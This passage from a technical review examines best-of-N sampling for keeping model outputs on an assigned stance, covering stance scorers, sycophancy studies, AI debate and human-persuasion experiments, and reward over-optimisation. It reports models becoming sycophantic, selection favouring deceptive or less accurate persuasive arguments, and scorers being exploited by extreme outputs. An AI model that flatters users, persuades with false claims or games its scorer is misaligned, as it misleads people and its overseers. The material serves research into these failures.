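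Three people also ranked the output of four systems for 100 posts, with 1 as the best rank. Two systems that used stance ranking averaged 2.38 and 2.39, compared with 2.56 for a simple model that didn't use it. The third system with stance ranking averaged 2.65, the worst of the four, although the classifier had scored it almost as high as the best system. The people didn't compare the same generator with and without stance ranking, so the study doesn't show how much selection itself improved the output for readers.

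Averaging sentence scores suits a counter-argument that should oppose its target throughout, but it penalises moderation. Suppose a mild argument for a fuel tax has one sentence conceding that some drivers would suffer, scored −0.8, and one concluding in favour, scored 0.9. It averages 0.05, so it ranks below an overstated argument with two sentences scored 0.9. For moderate targets, the response has to be scored as a whole.

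Both systems looked for as much of a quality as possible. Jin, Ge and Tian (2026), in *EmoStance*, instead looked for a match with a target, although the target was an emotional attitude such as reassurance or shared excitement. Their system predicts a suitable mixture of attitudes for the next reply in a conversation, $\hat{q}$, and samples four replies. It estimates the mixture $\tilde{q}$ that each reply expresses and picks the one with the lowest cross-entropy:

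$$-\sum_k \hat{q}_k \log \tilde{q}_k$$

The formula gives its lowest value when the two mixtures are the same. If the target is a single label, the formula reduces to minus the logarithm of that label's probability, so it ranks candidates exactly as the label score does. The general form could be useful when people disagree about the target's label, for example if 80% of readers call it "Agree" and 20% call it "Neutral".

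In 300 comparisons, human judges preferred the reply chosen from four candidates 156 times and the version without reranking 73 times. The other 71 were ties or cases where neither reply was good. Generating and scoring four replies took 4.02 times as long as generating one, and scoring was 0.52% of that time. The judges' preference suggests that readers can notice the benefit of matching a target even at N = 4. But the judges compared the quality of the replies, and nobody had assigned the attitude in advance.

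### When the right stance is in the pool but loses

The success rate of best-of-N is its coverage multiplied by its selection rate. The selection rate is how often the scorer picks an on-target candidate when at least one exists.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, measured the two rates separately. Their task was to predict which of several positions a Hacker News user would take in a new discussion, based on the user's earlier comments. The test set had 781 cases. The table shows results for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

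| Method | Coverage | Selection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct prediction | | | 27.5% |
| Four samples, model picks the consensus | 33.8% | 81% | 27.3% |
| Four different answers in one call, highest stated probability wins | 73.2% | 34.8% | 25.5% |

Independent samples usually repeated the same stance, so often the consensus was wrong and the pool contained no correct alternative. The last method, verbalized sampling, asks the model to propose four different answers and state a probability for each. It more than doubled the share of users whose correct stance appeared in the pool, but it selected that stance for only 34.8% of them, compared with 25% for a random choice among four different stances.

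A trained scorer did little better. Zhao and colleagues trained one to predict whether a response's stance matched the user's, then used it to choose from 16 responses by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 26.9% for a single response. Multiplying the scorer's output by a measure of each response's probability under the model lowered accuracy to 25.5%.

The scorer in this task had to infer what an unfamiliar person believed, whereas a scorer for a target position is given the position and only has to judge whether the text expresses it. That should make selection much easier, though judging the strength of a position is still error-prone. The 34.8% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how best-of-N would perform on stance drift.

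Measuring coverage and selection separately shows what to improve in both tasks. If a program saves every candidate, people can label a few complete pools to estimate both rates. Low coverage calls for a better prompt or more varied candidates, and a low selection rate calls for a better scorer.

Verbalized sampling may also be more useful when the target is known. Someone who needs an argument that mildly supports a fuel tax could ask for four arguments of clearly different strengths, then use the scorer to pick out the mild one. Whether this makes an on-target argument more likely would need testing.

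### Sycophancy and the missing direct test

No published study appears to have directly tested whether best-of-N reduces stance drift. Such a test would involve assigning positions, selecting among candidates and checking whether the selected responses express those positions. The closest experiments are on sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tests best-of-N sampling using two reward models: the one that helped train Anthropic's Claude 2, and a version meant not to reward sycophancy. Selecting with the Claude 2 reward model consistently gave more sycophantic responses than selecting with the other. Compared with no selection, however, the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects, and it reduced sycophancy on two of the measures.

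*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a condition that helps explain how selection can work in either direction. Let $U$ be a response's rank under the reward model, from 0 to 1. Best-of-N makes sycophancy more common when

$$\mathbb{E}[U^{N-1} \mid \text{sycophantic}] > \mathbb{E}[U^{N-1} \mid \text{not sycophantic}]$$

For large N, best-of-N sampling makes sycophancy more common if the highest-scoring responses are sycophantic more often than the rest. The same condition applies to overstatement. A scorer can give overstated arguments a low average score and still make them more common if a few score extremely well.

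Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, used best-of-N sampling to make training data. Their method, SMART, collects examples of step-by-step reasoning, then trains a model on them with reinforcement learning. Best-of-N was one of several ways to collect the examples, and it scored candidates by checking their final answers. The paper doesn't give N. The results labelled "Best-of-N" show how often models trained on the examples collected this way answered correctly despite pressure from the user.

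| Source of training examples | Llama 2, challenged | Mistral, challenged | Qwen2.5, challenged | Llama 2, misled | Mistral, misled | Qwen2.5, misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.4 | 18.3 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Samples at varied temperatures | 36.8 | 30.5 | 41.6 | 29.2 | 31.4 | 37.2 |
| Best-of-N | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 32.2 |
| SMART's tree search | 51.6 | 50.2 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 50.3 |

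"Challenged" means that the user questioned a correct answer, and "misled" means that the question contained a false claim. Best-of-N examples gave better results than samples at varied temperatures in five of the six columns, but either source gave most of the improvement over the untrained model. SMART's own search gave better results than both.

These figures support training on good examples, but they don't show how well best-of-N would work with an unchanged model. The scorer also had a correct answer to check against, which doesn't exist for questions such as whether to raise fuel tax.

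### Validating the scorer

A scorer can almost always identify which side a text takes and still fail to distinguish "Agree" from "Agree strongly". Validation therefore needs texts from across the whole scale, including many close to the target.

The Belief Engine study offers a good template. Its software keeps a debating agent's stance as a number from −1 (full opposition) to +1 (full support) and tells a language model to write accordingly. To check that the text expressed the number, Yang and colleagues took these steps:

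1. They set the stance to 21 values, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.1, for each of ten propositions.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote three responses at each value, or 630 in all.
3. GPT-5.4-mini rated each response from −1 to +1, seeing only the proposition and the text.
4. The researchers averaged each set of three ratings and compared the average with the assigned value.

The correlation between assigned stances and ratings was 0.959. The slope of the fitted line was 0.928, so responses assigned stances one point apart received ratings only about 0.93 apart. On individual propositions, the slope ranged from 0.849 for "We should adopt atheism" to 0.985 for "Social media brings more harm than good". The average error was 0.144.

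The correlation is high in large part because the scale is wide, and full support is easy to tell from full opposition. If the ratings are equally scattered across the scale, the correlation would be only about 0.7 for responses assigned +0.5 to +1, the range that matters for separating "Agree" from "Agree strongly".

Five evenly spaced stances would be 0.5 apart on this scale, with "Agree" covering 0.25 to 0.75. The root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 0.173. If the errors are normally distributed with that spread, about 15% of ratings for a text in the middle of the "Agree" range would fall outside it. Ratings of single responses would probably be less accurate, because the published figure uses averages of three.

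The check also tests the writer and the judge together, so their errors can cancel. If GPT-4o-mini overstates every position and GPT-5.4-mini rates every text as milder than it is, the ratings can match the assigned stances even though human readers would find the texts overstated. Yang and colleagues say the ratings still need to be compared with human readings.

To validate a scorer for best-of-N, a user can keep the grid of positions but replace the assigned stances with blind human labels. The test should also include candidates generated from the actual prompt, because texts written to be mild or strong may be easier to tell apart than real candidates that narrowly miss the target. The results should be broken down by stance and by proposition. For an "Agree" target, the most important figure is how often the scorer accepts arguments that people label "Agree strongly".

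Besides measuring accuracy on the average candidate, the user should sort the labelled candidates by score and check those at the top, because the winners come from there. If 78% of all candidates are overstated but 95% of the top-scoring tenth are, selection will increase overstatement even if the scorer is usually right. Such errors affect selection more as N grows, so people should also label some winners at the N the user plans to use.

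### Selecting at every turn

The five-turn example in the previous section showed how failures add up over a conversation. In general, if each of $T$ selections succeeds independently with probability $r$, they all succeed with probability $r^T$. A rate of 95% per turn sounds high, but over 20 turns it gives

$$0.95^{20} = 0.36$$

so nearly two conversations in three contain at least one response that is off target. To keep 90% of 20-turn conversations on target throughout, each turn must succeed 99.5% of the time. With a perfect scorer and a base rate of 14.7% per draw, that takes 34 candidates per turn instead of the 19 needed for 95%. At a base rate of 72.2%, it takes five instead of three.

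If failures are not independent across turns, a 95% on-target rate per turn doesn't determine how many conversations stay on target throughout. With 20 turns per conversation, as many as 95% of conversations could do so if the failures are concentrated in a few of them, but none would if every conversation had exactly one failure.

There is evidence that responses can become harder to keep on target as a conversation goes on. In work reviewed by *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the original instruction loses influence as the conversation grows. But *ContextEcho* (2026), which tested 23 models in long coding sessions, found that drift didn't build up slowly and uniformly, and that shortening the earlier conversation didn't reliably remove it. Inserting a single exchange of about 78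 tokens helped restore the assistant's usual manner. These results concern personas and instructions, so they may not apply to a fixed position on a proposition.

A fixed N becomes less effective if the chance that a single draw is on target falls during the conversation. If that chance drops from 50% to 20%, the probability that four candidates include an on-target response drops from 94% to 59%, and reaching a 95% probability takes 14 candidates instead of five. Drawing until the judge accepts a response, up to some maximum, adjusts the number of candidates automatically. The judge also needs to see the user's last message, because the stance of a reply like "Yes, I still think so" depends on what came before it.

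## Selecting the most persuasive argument for an assigned side

The scores in the previous section measure how well an argument matches a position. In a debate, the user often fixes only the side and wants the argument most likely to convince the judge. As a by-product, selecting for persuasiveness may help keep responses on that side, because conceding the case is unlikely to win the debate.

### Debaters selected to convince a judge

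Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used best-of-N to create debaters of different strengths. They wanted to know whether a judge can find the truth by hearing two better-informed models argue. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had two possible answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong. Each debater defended one answer over three rounds. Both debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judge saw only their arguments and a mark showing which quotations were genuine.

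In each round, the program selected each debater's argument in four steps:

1. Draw N arguments from the debater.
2. Place each one in the transcript beside a dummy reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
3. Ask GPT-4-Turbo, which can't see the story, which answer is correct. The score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the debater's assigned answer.
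4. Put the highest-scoring argument into the debate.

The dummy argument stands in for the opponent's real one, which doesn't exist yet because both debaters write at the same time. The dummy is very easy to beat. In one published example, two candidates received probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. That small gap is enough to pick a winner, but neither score measures how well the argument would do against a real reply.

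N ranged from 1 to 32. The table shows how often the debater named first won, averaged over both possible assignments of answers. Of the three judges, only GPT-4-Turbo also scored arguments for selection.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 against a single draw | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 against a single draw | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
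| Claude 2.1, best of 16 against best of 4 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 against best of 8 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 against best of 16 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 50.3% |

Selection made debaters more persuasive to all three judges, not only to the model that scored the arguments, although the gain was largest for that model in the first two rows. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving beyond N = 16. They suggest that the higher temperature they used at N = 32 may have made the arguments too varied.

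To stop the judge from favouring long arguments, the program rejected any outside a range of 70 to 150 words. It therefore generated three responses for each of the N candidates it needed, so best-of-16 took 48 responses per debater per round.

With best-of-16 debaters, GPT-4-Turbo as judge chose the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88% of the time, compared with 48% and 60% without any arguments. Accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, because selection helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than its opponent.

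The judge became less accurate when a single model, called a consultant, argued for one answer unopposed. In that setting, selection instead helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Choosing the most persuasive argument may therefore be riskier in a one-sided email than in a debate.

### Debaters that concede

The debaters in this experiment often conceded, mostly when defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards honesty. Concessions make the judge look better than it is, because a debater that admits defeat reveals the answer. If the wrong side always conceded, the judge would be 100% accurate and the debate would serve no purpose. They therefore chose prompts by how often debaters won across both sides, not by the judge's accuracy.

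They reported changing the task and the prompts to discourage concessions. They chose questions whose wrong answers were plausible enough to defend. Before the debate, they inserted a message in which the debater confirmed its assigned answer, which reduced concessions by Claude 2.1. Concessions were more common when the debater revised a draft after criticism from a second model, so they repeated the assigned answer in the revision prompt, along with instructions not to concede and permission to ignore any criticism that would undermine the debater's case.

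These remedies were fragile. Rewording a small part of one prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions, and some improvements for Claude models didn't carry over to GPT models. Prompting failed to solve the problem on other datasets, including one of general-knowledge questions.

Selection should have reduced concessions too, but Khan and colleagues don't report how often debaters conceded at each N. A concession should make the judge less likely to choose the debater's answer, so it should score badly. Suppose 20% of candidates concede, independently of one another, and the scorer ranks them all last. Then 49% of three-round debates would contain a concession from that debater at N = 1, but only 0.5% would at N = 4. If the debater instead always concedes on a fifth of questions and never on the rest, 20% of debates will contain a concession whatever N is.

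Khan and colleagues say that best-of-N discards unpersuasive arguments, which could include concessions. The closest evidence for this explanation is that scores varied more among the 16 candidates for a wrong answer than among those for a correct one. The consultants' results also fit, because discarding concessions would help consultants with wrong answers most. Khan and colleagues suggest another cause, that selection gives the model more chances to find a deceptive argument. The win rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

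A later experiment gives a reason not to use persuasiveness as a measure of how well a debater holds a position. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 people and nine model-based systems in two ways. For one ranking, crowdworkers compared excerpts from debates about British politics. For the other, a debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or retracting its own. The model-based systems took the top nine places in the crowdworkers' ranking, but the two rated most persuasive came 13th and 14th in the other.

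Those two systems generated candidate sentences, used another model call to choose the most persuasive set, and retrieved supporting material from a database. They ran at temperature zero, so this was not ordinary best-of-N. The models also judged whether they had conceded, so a low rank could reflect a greater readiness to concede rather than weaker arguments. That readiness is still a problem for someone who needs an assigned side defended.

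### Searching over solutions and critiques

An argument that beats a dummy opponent may fail against a real one. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment addressed this by sampling both sides of the exchange. A proposer model wrote solutions to a problem, and a critic attacked each one. In some versions, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, and the score was its probability of answering "yes".

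For each problem, the researchers drew 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took more than 50,000 responses and cost about $500 per problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could then calculate the effect of many different values of N from the same pool. If $K$ solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to $K$ (best), and best-of-$n$ draws from them with replacement, the solution with rank $r$ wins with probability

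$$\left(\frac{r}{K}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{K}\right)^n$$

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above $r$, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below it. With $K = 50$ and $n = 10$, the top solution is selected 18% of the time.

The full calculation is nested:

1. For each solution, apply best-of-$m$ to its critiques, favouring those that most reduce the judge's confidence in the solution.
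2. Average the judge's scores over the critiques that this selection would return.
3. Apply best-of-$n$ to the solutions, using these averages as their scores.
4. Calculate how often the selected solution is actually correct.

For example, suppose the judge scores a wrong program 0.9 and a correct one 0.8, so ordinary best-of-N picks the wrong program. If strong critiques lower the scores to 0.3 and 0.7, nested best-of-N picks the correct one.

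Arcadia Alignment tested this on 28 difficult problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof. Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, even though the judge's scores rose. Adding a critic prevented the drop in programming accuracy. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further in programming and puzzles but reduced it in formal proof.

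Selecting the strongest of ten critiques made almost no difference compared with using an ordinary one, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small effect. A comment posted under Arcadia Alignment's results suggests averaging the judge's scores over several critiques instead. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique usually added little.

One published pair of critiques shows what selection can reward. The proposer wrote a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a branching network. In the simplest test with two branches, the walk starts at a centre with one point on either side. The formula gives 6 steps, but the correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first point and an average of four more to reach the other.

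One critique included a calculated value of 6 and the claim that the formula was right by accident, and it left the judge 59% confident in the solution. The other included a calculated value of 4 and the claim that the formula was broken, and it reduced the judge's confidence to zero. Selection would favour the second critique, even though its calculated value was wrong, and its verdict was correct.

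This experiment can't show whether selection keeps a model on its side either, because the prompts told critics and rebutters that they were "forbidden from conceding" and the results don't include a concession rate. The weaker critique repeatedly confirmed the formula it was supposed to attack. Selecting the critiques that most reduce the judge's confidence would tend to discard it, much as it should discard an open concession.

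### Whether best-of-N can stand in for training

Arcadia Alignment intended the nested search as a less resource-intensive substitute for reinforcement learning, in which debaters would learn from the judge's verdicts. A training run depends on many technical settings, so a failure is hard to interpret. Best-of-N lets researchers vary how much selection each side gets and see what changes.

Arcadia Alignment argues that choosing from ten samples has more effect than one of the many steps in a training run. It says that one step barely changes how often the proposer wins, whereas best-of-N changed its win rate by more than 20 percentage points. Best-of-10 also produced over-optimisation in some tests. The group cites earlier work in which true quality followed a similar curve under best-of-N and reinforcement learning as the score rose, with reinforcement learning moving further along it.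 On this view, best-of-N shows the direction training would take but not how far it would go.

Best-of-10 sampling shifts the model's output distribution by at most 1.4 nats of KL divergence. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiments, true quality typically began to fall at about 10 nats. A debate format that works with best-of-10 could therefore still fail later in training.

Another difference is that best-of-N treats every problem separately, so a phrase that fools the judge has to appear by chance in each pool, while reinforcement learning can learn the phrase on one problem and use it on all of them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this, and that the similarity between the two methods is less clear when two players are optimised against each other.

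The group claims that success with best-of-N is necessary, though not sufficient, for success with training. "Necessary" may be too strong, because best-of-N will fail if good arguments are too rare to appear among 50 samples, while training might gradually make them common. Best-of-N is useful for finding debate formats that break easily. The group plans to compare it with full training runs, which would show how much more it can predict.

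The difference could help or hurt with stance drift. Training might teach a debater never to concede, which would help on prompts where every sampled candidate concedes, but it might equally teach the debater one kind of overstatement that impresses the judge on every topic.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply at every turn

Model judges only stand in for the people a debater or drafter wants to convince. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested selection on people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December. Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of it, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

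For some participants, a reward model chose each of the assistant's replies. The researchers had trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would be. At each turn, it selected from at least 12 candidates in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

| Models | Candidates per turn | Extra opinion change from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Two open Llama models | 12 | 2.32 points |
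| Developers' models, second experiment | 12 | −0.08 points (not significant) |
| Developers' models, third experiment | 20 | 0.80 points |

Across both experiments, models trained by their developers, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, gained an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models gave more consistent replies, which left the reward model less variation to choose from. All the candidates in a pool also came from the same prompt. Drawing from prompts with different strategies might have made selection more effective.

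Selection helped the open models more. With it, the opinion change produced by the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o without selection. Fine-tuning the open models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations produced no significant gain.

The gain came with a small loss of accuracy on the open models, where selection reduced the share of claims rated accurate by 2.22 percentage points. Replies also contained an average of 1.15 more claims to check per conversation. The study found much larger drops in accuracy that didn't come from best-of-N selection, such as a fall from 78% to 62% when a prompt told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence.

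False claims were probably a side effect of this approach, not the reason it worked. Telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information made it less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive. Checking facts before selecting for persuasion might therefore reduce persuasiveness only slightly, though Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test such a filter.

The main results cover opinion change and the accuracy of claims, but not how faithfully each reply expressed its assigned position. A reply could move a participant by 10 points whether it supported the position mildly, overstated it or conceded most of the participant's objections.

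### When the model favours the other side

A model may also argue less persuasively for a side it wouldn't choose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using four models and 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They asked each model for its view five times and took the most common answer as its prior view. They kept only questions on which the models' answers stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge.

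All four were more persuasive when the assigned side matched their prior view, as were consultants arguing without an opponent. This may be because a model has better arguments for views it already tends to express.

The judge's leaning could also produce this result. In debates where both models wrote at the same time, Claude 3.5 Haiku was highly consistent about which side of a question should win, with 84.5% agreement regardless of who was arguing. If language models tend to share views on these questions, a debater arguing for its prior view will often also be arguing for the judge's. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's views probably mattered a great deal. Separating the two explanations would require judges with known and differing views.

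A second test gave nearly the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's prior view and one against it. It generally rated the arguments against the prior view as better, clearer and more relevant. They also contained more evidence and attacked the opposing case more. An argument can evidently score well for quality and still fail to persuade a judge, so scorers for quality and persuasiveness aren't safely interchangeable.

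When the models could choose which side to defend, they often abandoned their prior view if the prompt described a judge who disagreed with it, but rarely did so without that description. This wasn't drift from an assigned position, but it suggests that describing the reader in a prompt could cause such drift, so it makes sense to measure the baseline drift rate with that description included.

### Adding a stance check

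A persuasion score can favour the assigned side only if the scoring method takes that side into account. Khan and colleagues' method did, because it used the probability given to the debater's own answer. A judge told only to pick the most persuasive argument could choose a strong one for the other side.

Even with the side specified, the score doesn't measure strength. Suppose the target is mild support for a higher fuel tax, and the score is the predicted change in a reader's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers here are invented:

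| Argument | Undecided reader | Opposed reader |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates the case for the tax | **+12** | −2 |
| Supports the tax mildly | +8 | +5 |
| Grants most objections and barely supports the tax | +3 | **+7** |

Selecting the argument that most persuades the undecided reader returns one that is stronger than the target position, and selecting for the opposed reader returns one that is weaker. A larger N would move the selected argument further from the target position if the added samples were mainly more extreme versions of what the chosen reader finds persuasive.

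The remedy is to apply the previous section's stance filter, remove candidates that contain false claims, and rank the rest by persuasiveness. In a debate, any firm defence of the assigned side is acceptable, so the stance filter may remove only concessions and reversals, leaving most of the candidates. If the target is a moderate position that the base model rarely expresses, few candidates will pass the filter, and choosing the most persuasive of them can add little.

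## Why a large N can make responses worse

A candidate can win because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Drawing more candidates raises the chance of finding a good response, but also the chance of finding one that the scorer badly overrates. Whether a larger N helps depends on the scorer's errors among the highest-scoring candidates.

### Part of every winning score is error

A candidate's score can be written as $S = V + X$, where $V$ is its true quality and $X$ is the scorer's error. Even if the errors average zero over all candidates, they average above zero among the winners, because a positive error helps a candidate win. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value.

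The simplest case has normally distributed quality and independent, normally distributed errors. If both average zero, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

The fraction of a high score that reflects quality is the square of the correlation between score and quality. At a correlation of 0.7, it is 0.49. The table gives the averages for the winner, in standard deviations of quality.

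| N | Winner's score | Part due to quality | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 2.52 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| 64 | 3.35 | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 256 | 4.04 | 1.98 | 2.06 |

As N grows, the winning response's quality and error both rise, and error stays at 51% of its score. For each standard deviation the score rises, quality rises by 0.7 of its own standard deviations. With errors like these, a larger N may waste money, but it never lowers the expected quality of the winning response.

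### When a few errors are enormous

Now suppose that, regardless of quality, one response in 1,000 gets a random scoring error large enough to rank it above every normal response, perhaps because the scorer mishandles odd formatting. If the pool contains one of these responses, best-of-N selects it, and its quality is only average. Otherwise the previous table applies.

| N | Pool contains a glitch | Winner's quality without glitches | Winner's quality with glitches |
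|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.64 | 1.54 |
| 256 | 23% | 1.98 | 1.53 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 2.27 | 0.82 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 2.54 | 0.04 |

Quality peaks at an N between 64 and 256. At larger N, the score keeps rising, but quality loses almost all it had gained. A user who tested the scorer on a few hundred responses might never have seen it make an error.

This is a simplified version of a heavy-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of responses above a score threshold returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score then nearly always comes from a very large error. If the independent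 errors are light-tailed enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without limit.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adds a case between these two. When quality has an upper limit, the outcome depends on the factor by which each extra point of error reduces the error's likelihood. With normal errors, this factor grows as errors get larger, so high quality becomes the more plausible explanation for an extreme score. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, the factor is constant, and the quality of the selected response levels off below the limit as N grows. With heavy-tailed errors, the factor approaches one, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

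Their simulations followed this pattern for N up to 512. With one mildly heavy-tailed error distribution, quality rose throughout the tested range, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. Quality that is still rising at the largest N tested therefore doesn't show that a larger N is safe.

### When quality falls below its starting level

In both cases above, the winner is on average at least as good as a single random draw. This always holds when errors are independent of quality, because a better response then has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one at every N. Selection can do worse than a random draw only if the errors depend on quality in a way that gives poor responses too many of the highest scores.

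A large N can make responses worse when scores vary more among poor responses than among good ones. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) compare the highest-scoring correct response with the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, then once N is large enough, the top-scoring response comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, even if that group's average is lower.

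For example, suppose half of all arguments are on target. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while off-target arguments average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. An on-target argument usually outscores an off-target one, so the scorer looks useful. But the chance that an argument is on target depends on its score as follows:

| Score | Chance of being on target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
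| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 12% |

At N = 4, the winner is on target about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a single draw. At N = 64 the advantage has gone, and at N = 256 the winner is on target only about 35% of the time. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point $n^\star$ from two gaps. Let $A$ be the difference between the two groups' average scores and $B$ the difference between their standard deviations. Then

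$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^2$$

Here $A = 1$ and $B = 0.5$, so $n^\star$ is about 7. The formula is only a rough guide, but it shows that a larger gap in averages delays the decline and a larger gap in spread makes it start sooner.

Two separate facts about the scorer therefore matter. How often a correct response outscores a wrong one decides whether the second draw helps. Which group supplies the highest scores decides what happens at large N. Yano and colleagues combine them into four patterns:

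| | Correct responses dominate the top | Wrong responses dominate the top |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct response usually outscores a wrong one** | Steady improvement | Improvement, then decline |
| **Wrong response usually outscores a correct one** | Decline, then improvement | Steady decline |

A scorer can fail even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are normally distributed, but only middling responses have any error. As selection becomes stronger, the expected quality of the selected response falls back to the average, because only middling responses can reach the highest scores.

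Plotting average quality against rank covers all these cases. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of responses with rank $u$ under the scorer, the winner's expected quality is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

This uses the same weights as the earlier section on how selection changes the model's responses. At N = 64, 47% of winners come from the highest-scoring 1% of responses. A scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on that 1%. The winner's quality can fall as N grows only if $Q$ falls somewhere.

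A decline in quality as N grows need not be permanent. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that the winner's expected quality has no more turning points than $Q$ does, and $Q$ can have several. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the winner's expected quality has at most one, which is too strong. Suppose responses are on target only if the scorer ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th. The winner is then on target 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 50 and 99% at N = 5,000, although such a scorer would be unusual.

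### The experiment that measured the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment on which most later work builds. Measuring true quality at many values of N would have taken a very large number of human ratings. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called it the gold reward model. The experiment had four steps:

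1. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote responses to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.
4. They selected responses with each proxy and scored the winners with the gold model.

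The proxy score kept rising with N, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted the gold score:

$$R(d) = d(a - bd), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$R$ is the gain over the base model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each proxy. The formula, chosen using results up to N = 1,000, accurately predicted new results up to N = 60,000.

The slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, so the gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where it equals $a^2/(4b)$. If the peak is at $d = 2$, the KL divergence there is 4 nats. From the formula for best-of-N's KL divergence,

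$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N} = 4, \quad \text{so} \quad \log N = 5 - \frac{1}{N}$$

Ignoring the small term $1/N$ gives $N = e^5 \approx 148$, and including it gives 147. The next table compares this curve with one for a weaker proxy that peaks at $d = 1$, where $N$ is about 6.

| N | Share of maximum gain, peak at d = 2 | Share of maximum gain, peak at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 96% |
| 16 | 90% | 87% |
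| 64 | 99% | 39% |
| 147 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 95% | below the base model |

A large N is harmful mainly when the proxy is poor. With the weaker proxy, 147 draws are no better than one. With the better one, the gain wouldn't reach zero until N was about 24 million, so going well past the peak mostly wastes computation.

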